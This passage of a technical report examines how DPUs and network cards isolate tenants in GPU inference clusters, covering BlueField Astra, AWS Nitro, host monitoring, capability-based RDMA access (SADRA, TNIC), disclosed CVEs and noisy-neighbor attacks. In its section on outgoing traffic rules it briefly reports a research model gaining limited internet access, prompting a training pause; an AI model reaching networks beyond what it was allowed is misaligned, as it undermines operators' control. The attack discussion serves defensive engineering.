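When a program on the host reads a file, the driver sends a read request to a drive that the DPU emulates on the PCIe connection. The DPU redirects the request to storage controller software running on the card (NVIDIA). That software can apply whatever checks the operator wants, then translates the request and sends it over the network to the real storage. The host never contacts the storage system directly, so the operator doesn't need to put storage passwords or network addresses on the host. A tenant who takes full control of the host can still request only the blocks of that host's emulated drive.

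NVIDIA's *DOCA SNAP Virtio-fs Service Guide* describes a version that works with whole files. The DPU connects to the network file system and presents the files to the host through another standard driver. Spectro Cloud points out that servers can also boot from an emulated drive and have no local storage, so the operator has no drives to erase when a tenant leaves.

The DPU can read everything the host writes to such a drive, unless the tenant encrypts it first.

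### Extending control to the east-west network

KV caches mostly travel on the east-west network, which earlier DPUs had little control over. Each GPU server had a BlueField DPU for north-south traffic and separate cards, which NVIDIA calls SuperNICs, for traffic between GPUs. NVIDIA ships BlueField-3 SuperNICs in NIC mode, which leaves their Arm cores inactive, partly to save power and improve network performance. Software on the host traditionally configured these cards, so a bare-metal tenant could change their settings.

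NVIDIA's controller can protect the east-west network by setting up InfiniBand partitions, or a similar separation on Ethernet, from outside the tenant's host. But the operator has to keep several systems consistent, because enforcement of the rules is split between the DPU and other equipment.

In January 2026, NVIDIA announced BlueField Astra, which gives the DPU control over both networks. In each Vera Rubin tray, dedicated connections link the BlueField-4 to every ConnectX-9 card. The operator sends a policy to the DPU through its management port. Software on the DPU's Arm cores then configures the cards over these connections, without using the host. The tenant can send and receive data through the cards but cannot access their management functions.

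The ConnectX-9 cards apply the rules themselves, because the DPU is too slow to handle the east-west traffic. NVIDIA says the DPU also collects measurements from the cards and coordinates encryption keys.

If a compromised decode worker tries to send an RDMA write to another tenant's server, a ConnectX-9 card with the right policy drops the write, even if the attacker has a valid remote key and full control of the host. The rules will normally allow a write to another of the same tenant's servers, because those servers need to exchange caches. Rules for a network interface also can't distinguish between two programs behind it.

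NVIDIA claims that with Astra the DPU controls "all network I/O to and from the compute node", but this excludes NVLink, whose traffic bypasses both kinds of card. NVIDIA's controller uses separate software to divide NVLink between tenants. According to the datasheet, Astra is available only on selected Rubin platforms with ConnectX-9 cards, so clusters with Blackwell GPUs, such as Colossus 2, must use the older arrangement.

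A single point of control makes mistakes less likely because the operator can write one policy for both networks. It also makes the DPU a more valuable target, since an attacker who took it over could change the rules on both.

### Amazon's Nitro and other designs

Amazon's cloud company, AWS, has used this approach for longer. According to Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, AWS launched its Nitro System in 2017 and now builds all its modern rental servers on it. Customers' programs run on the server's main board. Separate Nitro Cards provide the board's only connections to the outside, including its network and remote storage. The cards encrypt data as it leaves, and AWS says neither its staff nor customers can read the keys.

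AWS's *The components of the Nitro System* describes stricter control over the host than a network card alone could provide. A Nitro Security Chip on the main board controls the pins that hold the main processors in reset. It lets them start only after the main Nitro Card has checked its own software and then the main board's firmware. While the server runs, the chip also prevents them from changing firmware, which is especially important on bare metal, where no hypervisor can stop the tenant. NVIDIA's controller is meant to achieve the same result by locking firmware settings and checking versions, so more depends on the operator's software.

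According to AWS's *Passive communications design*, the Nitro hypervisor also never starts communication with other components and instead waits for commands from the card. If it did start communication, AWS would treat that as a sign of a flaw or a break-in and raise an alarm. This is a clever rule because an intruder in the hypervisor could do very little that looks normal.

AWS has used mathematical proof on some of the code. For example, it proved that the code on the main card that reads control messages from the network has no memory errors, whatever message it receives. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the architecture in 2023 and, according to AWS (2026), "affirmed all Nitro System security claims". An outside review is better evidence than AWS's word alone, but an architecture review can miss implementation mistakes.

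Intel and AMD sell cards with a similar division of labour. Chang and colleagues report that Intel's IPU E2200 combines 24 Arm cores with a packet pipeline, and that AMD's Pensando Salina 400 has 16 Arm cores and 232 packet-matching units. Engineers program both in P4, a language for describing how hardware should handle packets. A programmable pipeline could let an operator add checks without buying new hardware. However, anyone who can change that program can affect the boundary between tenants, and the program itself needs checking.

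The table applies Anderson's conditions to a tenant who controls the host. The entries on tampering for the last three designs are their makers' claims.

| Design | Does all traffic pass its checks? | Can the tenant change it? | Is it small enough to check completely? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firewall on the host | No, RDMA bypasses it | Yes | No |
| BlueField-3, default mode | North-south only | Yes, unless the operator locks it | No |
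| BlueField-3, Zero Trust mode | North-south only | No | No |
| BlueField-4 with Astra | North-south and east-west, but not NVLink | No | No |
| AWS Nitro | All that leaves the main board through Nitro Cards | No | AWS has proved parts of it |

BlueField fails the last test because of the software that controls it. The embedded switch is fairly simple, but every program that can write its rules is part of the security mechanism. On a BlueField, that includes a Linux system, a virtual switch and usually several of the operator's services. The Linux kernel alone has tens of millions of lines of code. Even if a DPU uses only a small part of them, it still runs far more code than the systems that Anderson considered too large.

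### Watching the host from the DPU

Network rules don't reveal what is happening inside the host. Operators usually install a monitoring program there, but an intruder with administrator rights can switch it off. NVIDIA's DOCA Argus service runs on the DPU instead. According to the *DOCA Argus Service Guide*, it reads selected parts of a Linux host's memory without any software on the host.

Argus identifies the host's Linux kernel version, then uses a map for that version to find the kernel's records of running programs and rebuild a list of programs, open files and network connections (NVIDIA). Containers started from the same image should behave alike, so Argus can compare each one with a record of normal behavior. It also compares hashes of the running programs with a list of expected hashes. If an attacker opened a command shell in a container meant only to serve a model, Argus could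 raise an alert even if the attacker had already disabled every monitoring program on the host.

But Argus gets its information from the host's kernel. NVIDIA describes the host's memory as "the authoritative source of truth", which is too generous, because an intruder who controls the kernel can alter the kernel's records. Malware has long done this to hide programs from other monitoring tools.

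A bare-metal tenant has even easier ways to avoid Argus. NVIDIA's controller lets tenants install any operating system, but Argus can inspect only Linux. NVIDIA's *DOCA SDK Documentation* describes an older release that also required the host to use a particular memory layout. NVIDIA's *DOCA Platform Framework (DPF) Documentation* lists requirements for the host kernel's settings for the IOMMU, the hardware that limits which memory a device may read. On bare metal, the tenant chooses those settings. Argus therefore seems useful for detecting intruders on an operator's own machines or those of a cooperative tenant, but not for monitoring a hostile tenant.

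For tenants, Argus is another way for the operator to read the host's memory. Trend Micro, which sells a security product built on Argus, says it takes information only from the kernel's records and never from user data. But this restriction is in the software. The older release needed permission to read memory across the entire host, and the service scans every system on the host by default. A confidential VM should prevent such memory access, but the operator would then lose the monitoring.

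NVIDIA claims its security software detects threats up to 1,000 times faster than other methods that need no program on the host, but it gives no test conditions for that figure. Trend Micro's praise isn't an independent test either, because the company is an NVIDIA business partner.

DOCA Vault works with the emulated storage described above and uses the same information to control access to files. When a program on the host asks to open, read or write a file, the DPU holds the request and uses Argus's data to identify the program that sent it. If the policy allows that program to perform that operation on the file, the request goes ahead. An inference server could then read a model's weights while a command shell on the same host could not, which would make the weights harder to steal.

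NVIDIA says that Vault keeps enforcing its policy even if the host's operating system is compromised. This is plausible for rules about the whole host, because the DPU can refuse to fetch a file no matter which program requests it. It is less plausible for rules about individual programs, because Vault identifies the requesting program from the host's memory, and an attacker who controls the kernel could presumably make a malicious program look like the inference server. An attacker could also take over the real inference server, which has permission to read the weights.

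### Rules for outgoing traffic

Firewall rules often focus on incoming connections, but an intruder usually needs outgoing ones too. The group behind the second ShadowRay campaign relied on them to fetch malware from sites such as GitHub and to control the servers remotely. A server that could reach only a few approved addresses would have been much less useful to the group.

A decode worker only needs to exchange messages with the scheduler, the prefill machines, and perhaps a cache store and a monitoring service. The operator can list these and have the DPU drop all other traffic. Users' answers need no outgoing rule, because the worker sends them over a connection that the scheduler or gateway opened. NVIDIA's DOCA Flow software supports this with connection tracking, in which the DPU records which side opened each connection and allows replies without allowing new connections in the same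 direction.

Rules on each server's DPU can limit access to the internet, as a central firewall could, and can also stop an intruder from moving to other servers inside the cluster.

Unwanted connections can come from a model as well as from an intruder. OpenAI paused training in September 2026 after a research model gained limited internet access. Models increasingly write and run their own programs, so an operator can't always predict which connections a server's software will try to open.

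Outgoing rules are only as precise as the addresses in them. If a worker needs to download models from a public storage service, an attacker may be able to upload stolen data to a different account at the same address. A rule that allows access to GitHub would have let the ShadowRay malware through. An attacker can also send small amounts of data out of a network by hiding it in the names used for name lookups. The operator can reduce these risks by keeping copies of models and software inside the cluster and giving workers no direct route to the internet. Even then, an attacker who controls a decode worker can put stolen data into the worker's answers to users, and to the DPU these look like ordinary replies.

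## Can a network card check and withdraw each process's access?

The rules on a DPU don't control which program on a machine may use which part of another machine's memory, or for how long. So a prefill worker that keeps a remote key after its request finishes can still write to the decode machine's pages, even if those pages now hold another user's conversation.

Serving software makes mistakes of this kind. *KVGuard* (Cheong, Kim and colleagues, 2026) collects 29 memory-safety bugs in KV-cache management code from the patch histories of vLLM and SGLang, and reports 8 new ones. One older bug let a request write into a block it shared with other requests, which then read a wrong word in the middle of their own prompts. In one of the new bugs, which occurs when SGLang runs prefill and decode separately and a prefill is cancelled, the program keeps using cache memory it has already freed. A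 rule about machines or tenants would not stop either bug.

*The Impact of RDMA on Agreement* (2019) explains that a program using ordinary RDMA can withdraw access to memory it owns by deregistering the region, after which the old permission no longer works. But the host's processor has to do this, and the paper proposes that the operating system's kernel control the permissions so that a malicious program can't change them. This protection fails if the attacker controls the kernel. If a decode machine has registered its whole cache as one region, deregistering it also cuts off every prefill machine at once.

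### Capabilities

A capability is an unforgeable reference that both identifies a resource, such as a range of memory, and grants rights to it. A program can use the memory only by presenting a capability for it. The idea dates from 1960s operating systems.

The holder of a capability can delegate it, which means giving another program a capability derived from it. Delegation can only narrow the rights. If $c'$ derives from $c$, then

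$$\text{memory}(c') \subseteq \text{memory}(c) \quad\text{and}\quad \text{permissions}(c') \subseteq \text{permissions}(c)$$

A process that is allowed to read and write 64 pages can give another process a capability to read just 16 of them. The recipient can never expand this capability to write to those pages or read any others. The delegating process can also forbid the recipient from passing the capability on.

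A remote key resembles a capability, but it works for anyone who obtains it, and attackers have guessed such keys.

The traditional way to make a capability revocable is to hand out a reference to an intermediary instead of to the object, then disable the intermediary to withdraw access. This works if every access passes through one checkpoint. In a cluster, many machines check accesses, and a revocation reaches them at different times. Until it arrives, a machine may keep accepting requests that it should refuse.

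### Two checks on every request

*SADRA* tries to solve this with a hardware controller on every machine's network card.

The attacker in SADRA's threat model controls all the software on the hosts, including the operating systems and hypervisors. This attacker can send a card any request, including one with a capability that has been altered, has expired or belongs to another process. But the attacker can't change the card's circuits or stored data, or forge its cryptographic codes. The design also trusts any management software that can change the card's data. In a commercial cluster, that software would belong to the operator, so SADRA, like a DPU, would not protect a tenant from the operator.

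SADRA splits each right into three linked capabilities.

| Capability | Location | Rights |
|---|---|---|
| Resource | The card of the machine with the memory | A range of memory, for use by one particular machine |
| Compute | The card of the machine that sends requests | All or part of that machine's rights |
| Process | The program that uses the memory | All or part of the compute capability's rights, for one process |

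When a program wants to read remote memory, it gives its own card a request and its process capability, a 256-bit token. The card verifies a code in the token to make sure nobody has altered it. It then checks that the request came from the process the token belongs to, that the matching compute capability is still valid, and that the memory range and operation are within the token's rights. If all these checks pass, the card replaces the token with a compute capability that the memory's card issued earlier, and sends the request on.

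The network card on the memory side checks the request again. It verifies that the compute capability is genuine, that the request came from the right machine, that the range and operation are allowed, and that the corresponding resource capability is still valid. Neither card has to contact the other or the host's software to decide.

Checking access only at the network card on the machine that holds the memory would not be enough, because that card can't determine which process on a distant machine made a request. It would have to rely on the sending host to identify the process, and the attacker may control that host. Checking only at the sender's card would fail if access had been revoked but the card had not yet received the revocation.

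The memory's card makes the coarser of the two checks, testing a request against the rights of the sending machine, which may be wider than those of the process. An attacker who broke into a sender's card could therefore presumably use everything that machine was allowed to use, but nothing more. SADRA's guarantees don't cover this case, because the design assumes that no card is compromised.

### An access that arrives too late

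Suppose machine M stores KV caches for several other machines. A process on machine A is allowed to read and write 64 pages there, and it needs to share 16 of them, read-only, with a process on machine B.

A's card checks that the process may delegate, then asks M's card to set up the new access. M's card creates a resource capability that lets machine B read those 16 pages, and sends B's card a matching compute capability. B's card uses the compute capability to make a process capability, which it gives to the process on B. Meanwhile, A's card and process each receive a revocation handle, which can cancel the delegation but can't be used to read, write or delegate.

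Later, B's task ends and the process on A uses its handle to revoke the access. A's card confirms that the handle belongs to that process and forwards the revocation to M's card. M's card checks the source and puts a fence on the resource capability. A fence is a stored mark that makes the card refuse every request that depends on that capability, including requests from anyone B's process has passed the access to.

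Machine B has no record of these changes. When its process asks to read one of the 16 pages, B's card forwards the request because the token is genuine, the process is the right one, and the compute capability still looks valid. M's card finds the fence and refuses the request. B's card can then fence its own outdated copy and delete it later.

The order of these steps is the design's main achievement, because access ends when M's card installs the fence, however long the other machines take to catch up. For the fence to survive a crash, the card must save it permanently before confirming the revocation, and the card must never reuse an old capability's identifier.

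Revocation can't undo earlier reads, so B keeps any data it has already copied. The fence also takes effect only if the request for it arrives. An attacker who controls A's operating system could stop the process from ever using its handle, and SADRA's guarantees don't cover attacks that only block messages.

### What the prototype achieved

The prototype connected two computing machines and one memory machine over 100-gigabit links. Its controllers ran on FPGAs, chips whose circuits engineers can reconfigure. The baseline was the same system without the checks, and its speed peaked at 90 to 91 gigabits per second.

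With 64 tenants and 4-kilobyte requests, SADRA reached 89.542 gigabits per second, compared with 89.545 without checks. In 94 of 96 configurations, the difference was at most 1% in either direction. The checks always added less than a microsecond to the average response time.

A second test used a recommendation model designed by Meta. Each prediction needed 26 small reads from remote memory and one write. The model ran at most 1.76% slower with SADRA, which checked about 1.42 million requests per second at the highest speed. The predictions were identical with and without SADRA in all 48 pairs of runs.

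Deleting 128 revoked capabilities took 132 clock cycles, or 528 nanoseconds, and deleting 4,096 took 4,100 cycles, so the time grows by one cycle per capability. This delay hardly affects security, because the fence already blocks access while the card deletes them.

*SADRA* also compares its system with 22 earlier capability systems on six criteria: checks between machines, separate rights for each process, fine-grained memory ranges, delegation that only narrows rights, quick revocation, and recovery after a failure. Only SADRA fully meets all six. However, its designers adapted the criteria to the problem they wanted to solve, and many of the older systems ran on single computers and did not need to check requests between machines.

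FractOS, a system from 2022, already ended access at the owner's side without waiting for other machines to clean up. But its controllers are ordinary Linux programs, and it doesn't check each request at both the sender and the resource. SADRA's main advance is therefore combining immediate revocation with two hardware checks.

### What the proofs cover

The researchers proved four properties of a mathematical model of SADRA. A process can get a valid capability only through allocation or permitted delegation. Delegation never adds rights. After a revocation takes effect, the responsible card rejects every later request that depends on the revoked capability. If a process reserves memory for its exclusive use, no other process can gain rights to that memory.

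The core of the revocation proof is short. In the model,

$$\text{access allowed} \iff \text{sender's card accepts} \,\wedge\, \text{memory's card accepts}$$

The network card that controls access to the memory accepts a request only if the resource capability is active. A fenced capability is never active, so the card rejects every request that uses it, regardless of what the sender's card has stored.

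The researchers also checked the model with SPIN, a program that searches a model's possible states for violations. The complete proofs and the details of the SPIN check are in a separate technical report, so the paper does not indicate how large a system SPIN explored.

None of this proves that the prototype works like the model. Its controllers consist of about 20,000 lines of VHDL, a language for describing circuits, which the analysis doesn't cover. The researchers tested the prototype with forged capabilities, requests for extra rights, revoked capabilities and requests for other tenants' memory. It refused every attempt, but testing four kinds of attack can't rule out a mistake elsewhere in the circuits. The tests also didn't include a crash, so the recovery rules have been designed but not tested.

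### From the prototype to a GPU cluster

The prototype checked around 2.7 million 4-kilobyte requests per second, and a BlueField-4 at full speed would have to check about 24 million. At the prototype's clock rate of 250 million cycles per second, that leaves about ten cycles per request. Dedicated circuits could probably check requests that fast, but nobody has demonstrated it. The prototype also carries its requests over TCP/IP instead of RoCE or InfiniBand, so an operator couldn't simply add it to existing cards.

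How the card identifies a process may be a more serious weakness. The prototype identifies each process by the hardware queue its requests arrive through. An operating system can normally write to its programs' memory, so an attacker who controlled it could presumably put requests into a victim's queue. The attacker would gain only the victim's rights, and only until they were revoked, but the card would have mistaken the attacker's requests for the victim's.

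*Space-Control* (Goswami, Peisert and colleagues, 2026) deals with this problem inside the processor. It applies to CXL, a standard that lets several machines use the same memory device directly. Today, once a machine has permission to use a region of that memory, every process on the machine can reach it. Space-Control adds a hardware unit that identifies each process partly by its page table, the list that maps the process's memory. Only code running as an ordinary program can activate the identity, so the operating system can't claim it. Another unit checks each access against a table of permissions, and changing the table automatically invalidates the copies on all machines.

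This gives stronger evidence of the source of each request, but it needs new processors as well as new network equipment. Goswami and colleagues tested it only in simulation and report an average slowdown of 3.3%. However, the slowdown depends heavily on how finely the owner divides the memory. With a separate permission for every 4 kilobytes, one program needed 3.8 times as many processor cycles per instruction.

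Even if the card could identify every process perfectly, it could not separate a chatbot's users, because they share one serving program with rights to everyone's pages. The operator could issue a separate capability for each request's pages and revoke it when the request ends. This should stop some late writes between machines, but it wouldn't stop the program from mixing up two users' data inside its own GPU. The checker that Cheong and colleagues built follows individual requests and detects all 29 of the older bugs, but they intend it for testing software before release, not for permanent use.

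SADRA also excludes side channels and denial of service, so a neighbour might still learn something from request timing or flood a card with invalid requests.

### Authenticating messages between untrusted hosts

A trusted card can also help guard against false messages from a compromised machine. Capabilities don't stop these messages, because they only limit what a program may do to memory. Suppose three machines each keep a copy of a cluster's list of workers. If the first is compromised, it could tell the second that a worker has left and the third that the worker is still there.

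A system usually needs $3f+1$ machines to tolerate $f$ compromised ones, while $2f+1$ are enough if machines can only crash. *TNIC* (Giantsidi, Pritzi and colleagues, 2025) uses a network card to reduce the requirement for compromised machines to $2f+1$ as well. An operator would then need three machines instead of four to tolerate one compromised machine.

The card keeps a secret key and a message counter for each connection, and the host can't access the key. For every outgoing message, the card computes an HMAC over the contents, the counter and its own identity. The receiving card recomputes the HMAC and accepts the message only if it matches and the counter has the next expected value, so it detects forged, repeated and missing messages. A third machine can also verify who originally sent a forwarded message. Since each counter value belongs to only one message, a machine can't send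 two conflicting messages under the same number.

Giantsidi and colleagues proved these properties with Tamarin, a tool for analysing security protocols. The proof covers a model of the protocol. Users still have to trust the card's manufacturer and the company that supplies its circuit design. The trusted part has 2,114 lines of code, whereas putting the whole application in a confidential VM would mean trusting about 2.3 million lines, most of them in the operating system.

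This protection adds much more delay than SADRA's checks. Producing one code took 23 microseconds, including 16 to move data between the host and the card. Sending a message took 3 to 20 times as long as with an unprotected RDMA card, and the delay grew with message size because the card can't compute an HMAC in parallel.

TNIC compares better with systems that compute the codes in a protected part of the main processor. Complete applications ran up to six times as fast with TNIC. However, the servers in that test had no TNIC cards, so the researchers simulated the cards' delays in software. Running the whole replication program in confidential VMs was about 2.5 times as fast as the comparable TNIC version, but it requires trusting all that extra software.

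One card supports up to 32 connections. That limit and those delays make TNIC a poor fit for moving KV caches among many machines. It would suit a few schedulers that exchange short messages and must agree on which workers exist.

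## How has the isolation provided by DPUs failed?

SADRA and TNIC assume that nobody can take over the network card, and so does an operator who relies on a DPU to contain hostile tenants. In July 2026, NVIDIA disclosed three flaws that could let a tenant run code on the card itself.

### Three critical flaws

NVIDIA published CVE-2025-23350 and CVE-2025-23351 on 1 July with identical descriptions. Both flaws are in the command interface that a server's software uses to set up queue pairs and other resources on BlueField DPUs and ConnectX cards. A crafted command can cause a write outside the memory reserved for it. The attacker needs only a virtual function, and Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-54608* (2026) notes that a tenant's virtual machine or container may well have one.

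Zero Trust mode probably doesn't protect against these two flaws. It closes channels that a tenant can do without, such as firmware updates, but a tenant who uses RDMA must be able to send commands to the card.

CVE-2026-65094 is in Virtio-Net, the software that makes a BlueField-3 look like a standard network device to a virtual machine. According to Cyber Security News' *NVIDIA BlueField Vulnerability Enables Code Execution Attacks*, a low-privileged user of the virtual machine could exploit it with a crafted message. It is a write-what-where flaw, which lets the attacker choose both the data and where in memory to write it.

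NVIDIA has fixed all three. The table combines the version numbers from Cyber Security News with those in Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-23351* (2026), a copy of NVIDIA's record.

| Flaw | Affected part | Fixed in the general release | Fixed in long-term support releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-23350, CVE-2025-23351 | Firmware of BlueField and ConnectX | 46.3008 | 43.8002, 39.8002, 35.8002 |
| CVE-2026-65094 | Virtio-Net on BlueField-3 | 25.10.6 | 25.10.2, 24.10.50, 23.10.23 |

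CVE-2025-23351 also affects the much older ConnectX-4 cards, which have fixes of their own.

NVIDIA found the Virtio-Net flaw itself. Its records for the other two don't say who found them. There are no reports of attacks using any of the three flaws. OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-23350* (2026) lists that flaw's exploitation status as "none", and OffSeq's *CVE-2026-65094* (2026) found neither attacks nor public exploit code for the Virtio-Net flaw as of 20 November. But an intrusion on a card would be hard to notice, because the monitoring programs that operators usually install run on the host.

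### What the score of 9.0 means

All three flaws score 9.0 out of 10 on CVSS, the standard severity scale, and have the same rating on every criterion. The attacker must be on the same network as the card or in the same administrative domain, but needs only an ordinary user's privileges, no special conditions and no action by anyone else. A successful attacker could read or change everything on the affected system, or shut it down.

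The remaining rating is "scope changed", which OffSeq explains as a flaw in one component that damages another component managed by a different authority. Here the flaw is in the card, and the damage could presumably reach the host and other tenants. This is the most worrying rating for a device meant to keep tenants apart. With unchanged scope, the same flaw would score 8.0 under the CVSS formula, which is high instead of critical.

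A flaw with the same effects would score the maximum of 10 if anyone could exploit it over the internet. That difference in score matters less in a cluster that rents out virtual machines, because an attacker can get the required position and privileges by becoming a customer. A company that runs only its own software on the cards is at less risk. All the scores come from NVIDIA, and the US vulnerability database had not yet analysed CVE-2025-23350 when OpenCVE's entry last changed in October.

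### How far could one compromised card reach?

NVIDIA's records for the command-interface flaws mention code execution "on the device" but do not specify whether the attacker would control only the network firmware or the Arm cores as well. Control of the firmware would probably be enough to bypass the firewall rules. An attacker who controlled the Arm cores would gain everything the operator has delegated to the DPU, including the network rules, any data the host writes unencrypted to an emulated drive and, if Argus is running, access to the host's memory. On a Vera Rubin tray with Astra, that also includes the settings of every ConnectX-9 card.

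If several tenants share the server, the attacker could therefore spy on the others. On bare metal, no other tenants share the machine, but the attacker could still send packets labelled with another tenant's VXLAN number. VXLAN doesn't authenticate these labels, so the switches and other tenants' DPUs would have to reject such packets.

The damage also depends on which passwords and keys the card holds. If all the cards share a storage password, a thief who steals it from one card gains access to every server's data. Giving each card its own password, valid only for its server's drives, limits the thief to that server's data.

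### Flaws in the management software

A compromised DPU may also be able to contact the software that manages it. NICo, NVIDIA's controller for bare-metal clusters, treats every tenant's machine as untrustworthy, but NVIDIA disclosed 14 flaws in it on 22 September 2026, according to Security NEXT's *「NVIDIA Infrastructure Controller」に複数の脆弱性* (2026). The worst, with a severity score of 9.8, was a hard-coded credential, which is a password or key built into the program. Anyone who can read the code can learn it, and NICo is open source. Another flaw was a missing authentication check on an important function. Both affect versions up to 1.9 and are fixed in version 2.0.

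NVIDIA's Unified Fabric Manager (UFM), which manages InfiniBand networks, had similar problems a month earlier. *NVIDIA Releases Security Fixes for UFM Enterprise and DGX Spark* (Do Son, 2026) reports that a logged-in user could exploit an authentication error in UFM's web interface to run code and gain more privileges. That flaw scored 8.8. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-24166* (2026) describes another flaw, a hard-coded cryptographic key in the part of UFM that manages login sessions. Do Son found no confirmed attacks on UFM.

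These flaws could expose far more tenants than a flaw in one card. An attacker who controlled NICo could presumably change the settings of every server it manages, and NVIDIA's largest Blackwell design has 18,432 servers. An attacker who controlled UFM could presumably move machines between InfiniBand partitions, and those partitions may be all that separates two tenants' unencrypted KV caches. An operator could limit the damage by running several controllers, each responsible for part of the cluster, but would then have more systems to maintain.

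The cards' management interfaces have had authorisation errors too. AhnLab's *NVIDIA Product Security Update Advisory* lists CVE-2025-23256, a flaw from September 2025 in which BlueField's management interface did not properly check users' permissions. Better memory safety would not prevent this kind of mistake. CVE-2025-23299, disclosed that October, let an attacker run code through the management interface, but only if the attacker already had high privileges, according to GCVE (2025). It was therefore less useful to an ordinary tenant.

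### Does a DPU reduce the risk or concentrate it?

The usual argument for a DPU is that it shrinks the attack surface, the places where an attacker could try to break in. A tenant can do almost anything on the host but can reach the DPU only through a few interfaces.

Two recent Linux flaws let virtual machines read their host's memory. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) reports that the first worked in live sandboxes run by Vercel, a cloud company, and that researchers also used it to run code on a host, but only in laboratory tests. A month later, according to The Hacker News' *Linux KVM Flaw CVE-2026-99312 Lets Guest VMs Access Host Memory* (2026), researchers used the second to read 127 gigabytes of memory from a host at DigitalOcean, another cloud company. A DPU would not have prevented either read, because a virtual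 machine doesn't need the network to read memory on its own server. But it could have limited what an intruder did next, because an intruder who gained control of the host could delete a firewall there but would need another flaw to delete one on the DPU.

The opposing argument is that a DPU concentrates privilege in a complicated device. A BlueField runs Linux and several of the operator's services, and it may control networking, storage and monitoring. Operators also install the same DPU model throughout a cluster, so one flaw can affect every server.

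Tenants can't reach most of the code on the card, and a flaw in how Linux runs virtual machines is harmless on a card that runs none. The amount of code alone therefore overstates the risk. But the three flaws from July were in code that tenants need to reach, so hiding the rest would not have helped.

Replacing DPUs with ordinary network cards would not have avoided CVE-2025-23350 and CVE-2025-23351, which also affect ConnectX cards. But an attacker gains less by compromising an ordinary card, because it doesn't hold the operator's storage passwords or scan the host's memory.

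For bare metal, the DPU still seems clearly better than a firewall on the host, which a tenant can switch off without exploiting any flaw. Its advantage is less clear for virtual machines, where a hypervisor already separates the tenant from the operator's rules. A virtual function lets a virtual machine communicate with the DPU without going through the hypervisor, so an attacker can target whichever of the two is easier to break into.

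Operators can reduce this risk by giving virtual functions only to workloads that need them. A web server can use a slower network device provided by the hypervisor, but a decode worker that receives KV caches over RDMA probably can't. Operators can also leave services such as Argus off the card when they don't need them, and enforce some of the rules again in the network switches.

### Updating thousands of cards

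Fixing the July flaws requires at least two updates, because Virtio-Net and the card's firmware are versioned separately. NICo and UFM need updates too. New firmware normally takes effect only after a reset, which interrupts the server's network connection. On a 72-GPU rack, resetting the card in one tray can stop a job that uses all the GPUs. On bare metal, the operator may have to interrupt a tenant or wait for the tenant to leave.

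Some operators can't simply install the latest general release. NVIDIA warns in its *ConnectX-7 Firmware Release Notes* (2026) that the June 2026 version is not intended for "GB/B customers", who should use a different package. These customers presumably own Grace Blackwell and other Blackwell systems, and therefore many of the largest GPU clusters.

Companies that buy complete servers may wait even longer for fixes. Vulners' *Security Bulletin* (2025) dates one group of NVIDIA network flaws to 2 September 2025. Dell released fixes for some of them almost six months later, on 26 February 2026 (Dell, *DSA-2026-119*, 2026). For CVE-2025-23299, the delay was a little over four months (Dell, *DSA-2026-121*, 2026). Customers may have been able to get the firmware from NVIDIA sooner.

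Operators who kept up with new releases were probably safe from the command-interface flaws well before NVIDIA disclosed them. General release 46.3008 fixes the flaws, and NVIDIA was already shipping the later version 47.1026 in October 2025, nine months before the disclosure. Such early fixes give operators a head start over attackers, but they help much less if operators wait for a security bulletin before updating.

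Public vulnerability databases gave operators little help. On the day of publication, Positive Technologies reported that it had no information about a version that fixed CVE-2025-23350. A month later, OpenCVE's AI-generated analysis still gave no version numbers, although NVIDIA's record included them. NVIDIA released its fix for the Virtio-Net flaw on 28 July, according to AhnLab's *Security Update Advisory for NVIDIA (Networking Bluefield ConnectX) Products* (2026), but OffSeq dates the official CVE record to 20 November. An operator whose scanning software relies on those records could have missed the flaw for almost four months.

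### Slowing down a neighbour without breaking a rule

A tenant can also harm others on the same card without taking it over. *Noisy Neighbor* tested this on two servers, each with a BlueField-3, and gave each Docker container its own virtual function. The attacker had a container on one server and a decoy container beside the victims on the other. It sent RDMA requests between the two, following the protocol and never accessing the victims' memory.

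| Attack | Card resources under pressure | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Many connections full of small requests | Connection records, request queues and processing pipelines | A victim's bandwidth fell from 26.61 to 1.64 gigabits per second |
| Requests for constantly changing addresses | Caches for address translations and connections | A victim's delay rose from 1.56 to 1,746 microseconds |
| Requests at the highest possible rate | Processing pipelines and receive buffers | The card sent up to 44,440 signals to pause incoming traffic |

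Part of the loss occurs because the card divides its capacity by connection rather than by tenant, so a tenant can get a larger share by opening more connections. In a test with three victims that had 6, 3 and 1 connections, each victim received about 2.65 gigabits per second per connection before the attack. But this doesn't explain the whole loss. In the test with one victim, the attacker never used more than 5 gigabits per second. Together they moved less than 7, compared with the 26.6 that the victim had moved alone, so most of the lost bandwidth went unused.

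The exact losses may not apply to production clusters, because the test servers had desktop processors and the victim, even when undisturbed, used only a small part of the 400 gigabits per second that a BlueField-3 can forward. If a 400-gigabit card lost 94% of its throughput, transferring the earlier 33-gigabyte KV cache would take about 11 seconds instead of two-thirds of a second.

Correct access rules can't prevent these attacks. A rule determines whether a request may go ahead, and all the attacker's requests were allowed. Each request used some of the card's memory and processing time, which the virtual functions share first come, first served.

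Limiting the attacker's bandwidth helped only a little. The researchers capped it at 4 gigabits per second and gave it a low priority, but the victims still ran 73.4% below their normal speed. The attacker had already been using less than 5 gigabits per second, so the cap had little traffic to cut. An effective limit would also have to cover connections, requests and cache use.

*Noisy Neighbor* proposes a defence called HT-Verbs, in which software on the DPU would measure each container's use of the card, for example every 100 milliseconds, and classify the card's resources as hot, warm or cold by demand. It would slow down or block containers that overused the hot ones. The researchers have not built it, so nobody knows whether it could react fast enough or distinguish an attack from a sudden burst of legitimate KV cache transfers. It would also add another privileged program to the DPU.

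An older design, FairNIC, instead divides a card's processor cores, buffers and caches among the tenants in advance. *Noisy Neighbor* notes that FairNIC ran at the full speed of its 25-gigabit card. Fixed shares are easier to reason about than changing thresholds, but a busy tenant can't use an idle tenant's share. Operators who can afford to give each tenant a whole server can avoid sharing the card.

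## What separates workloads that share GPUs or GPU links?

Giving each tenant a whole server leaves expensive GPUs idle when the tenant's model is small, so many operators put several tenants on one server, or even on one GPU. A DPU can't keep those tenants apart. It checks the packets and disk requests that leave a server, but two programs on the same GPU share its memory chips and caches without sending either. NVLink traffic between GPUs also bypasses the DPU and goes through separate switch chips called NVSwitches. The host's software, the GPU and the NVSwitches therefore have to separate the tenants.

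### Containers with a shared driver

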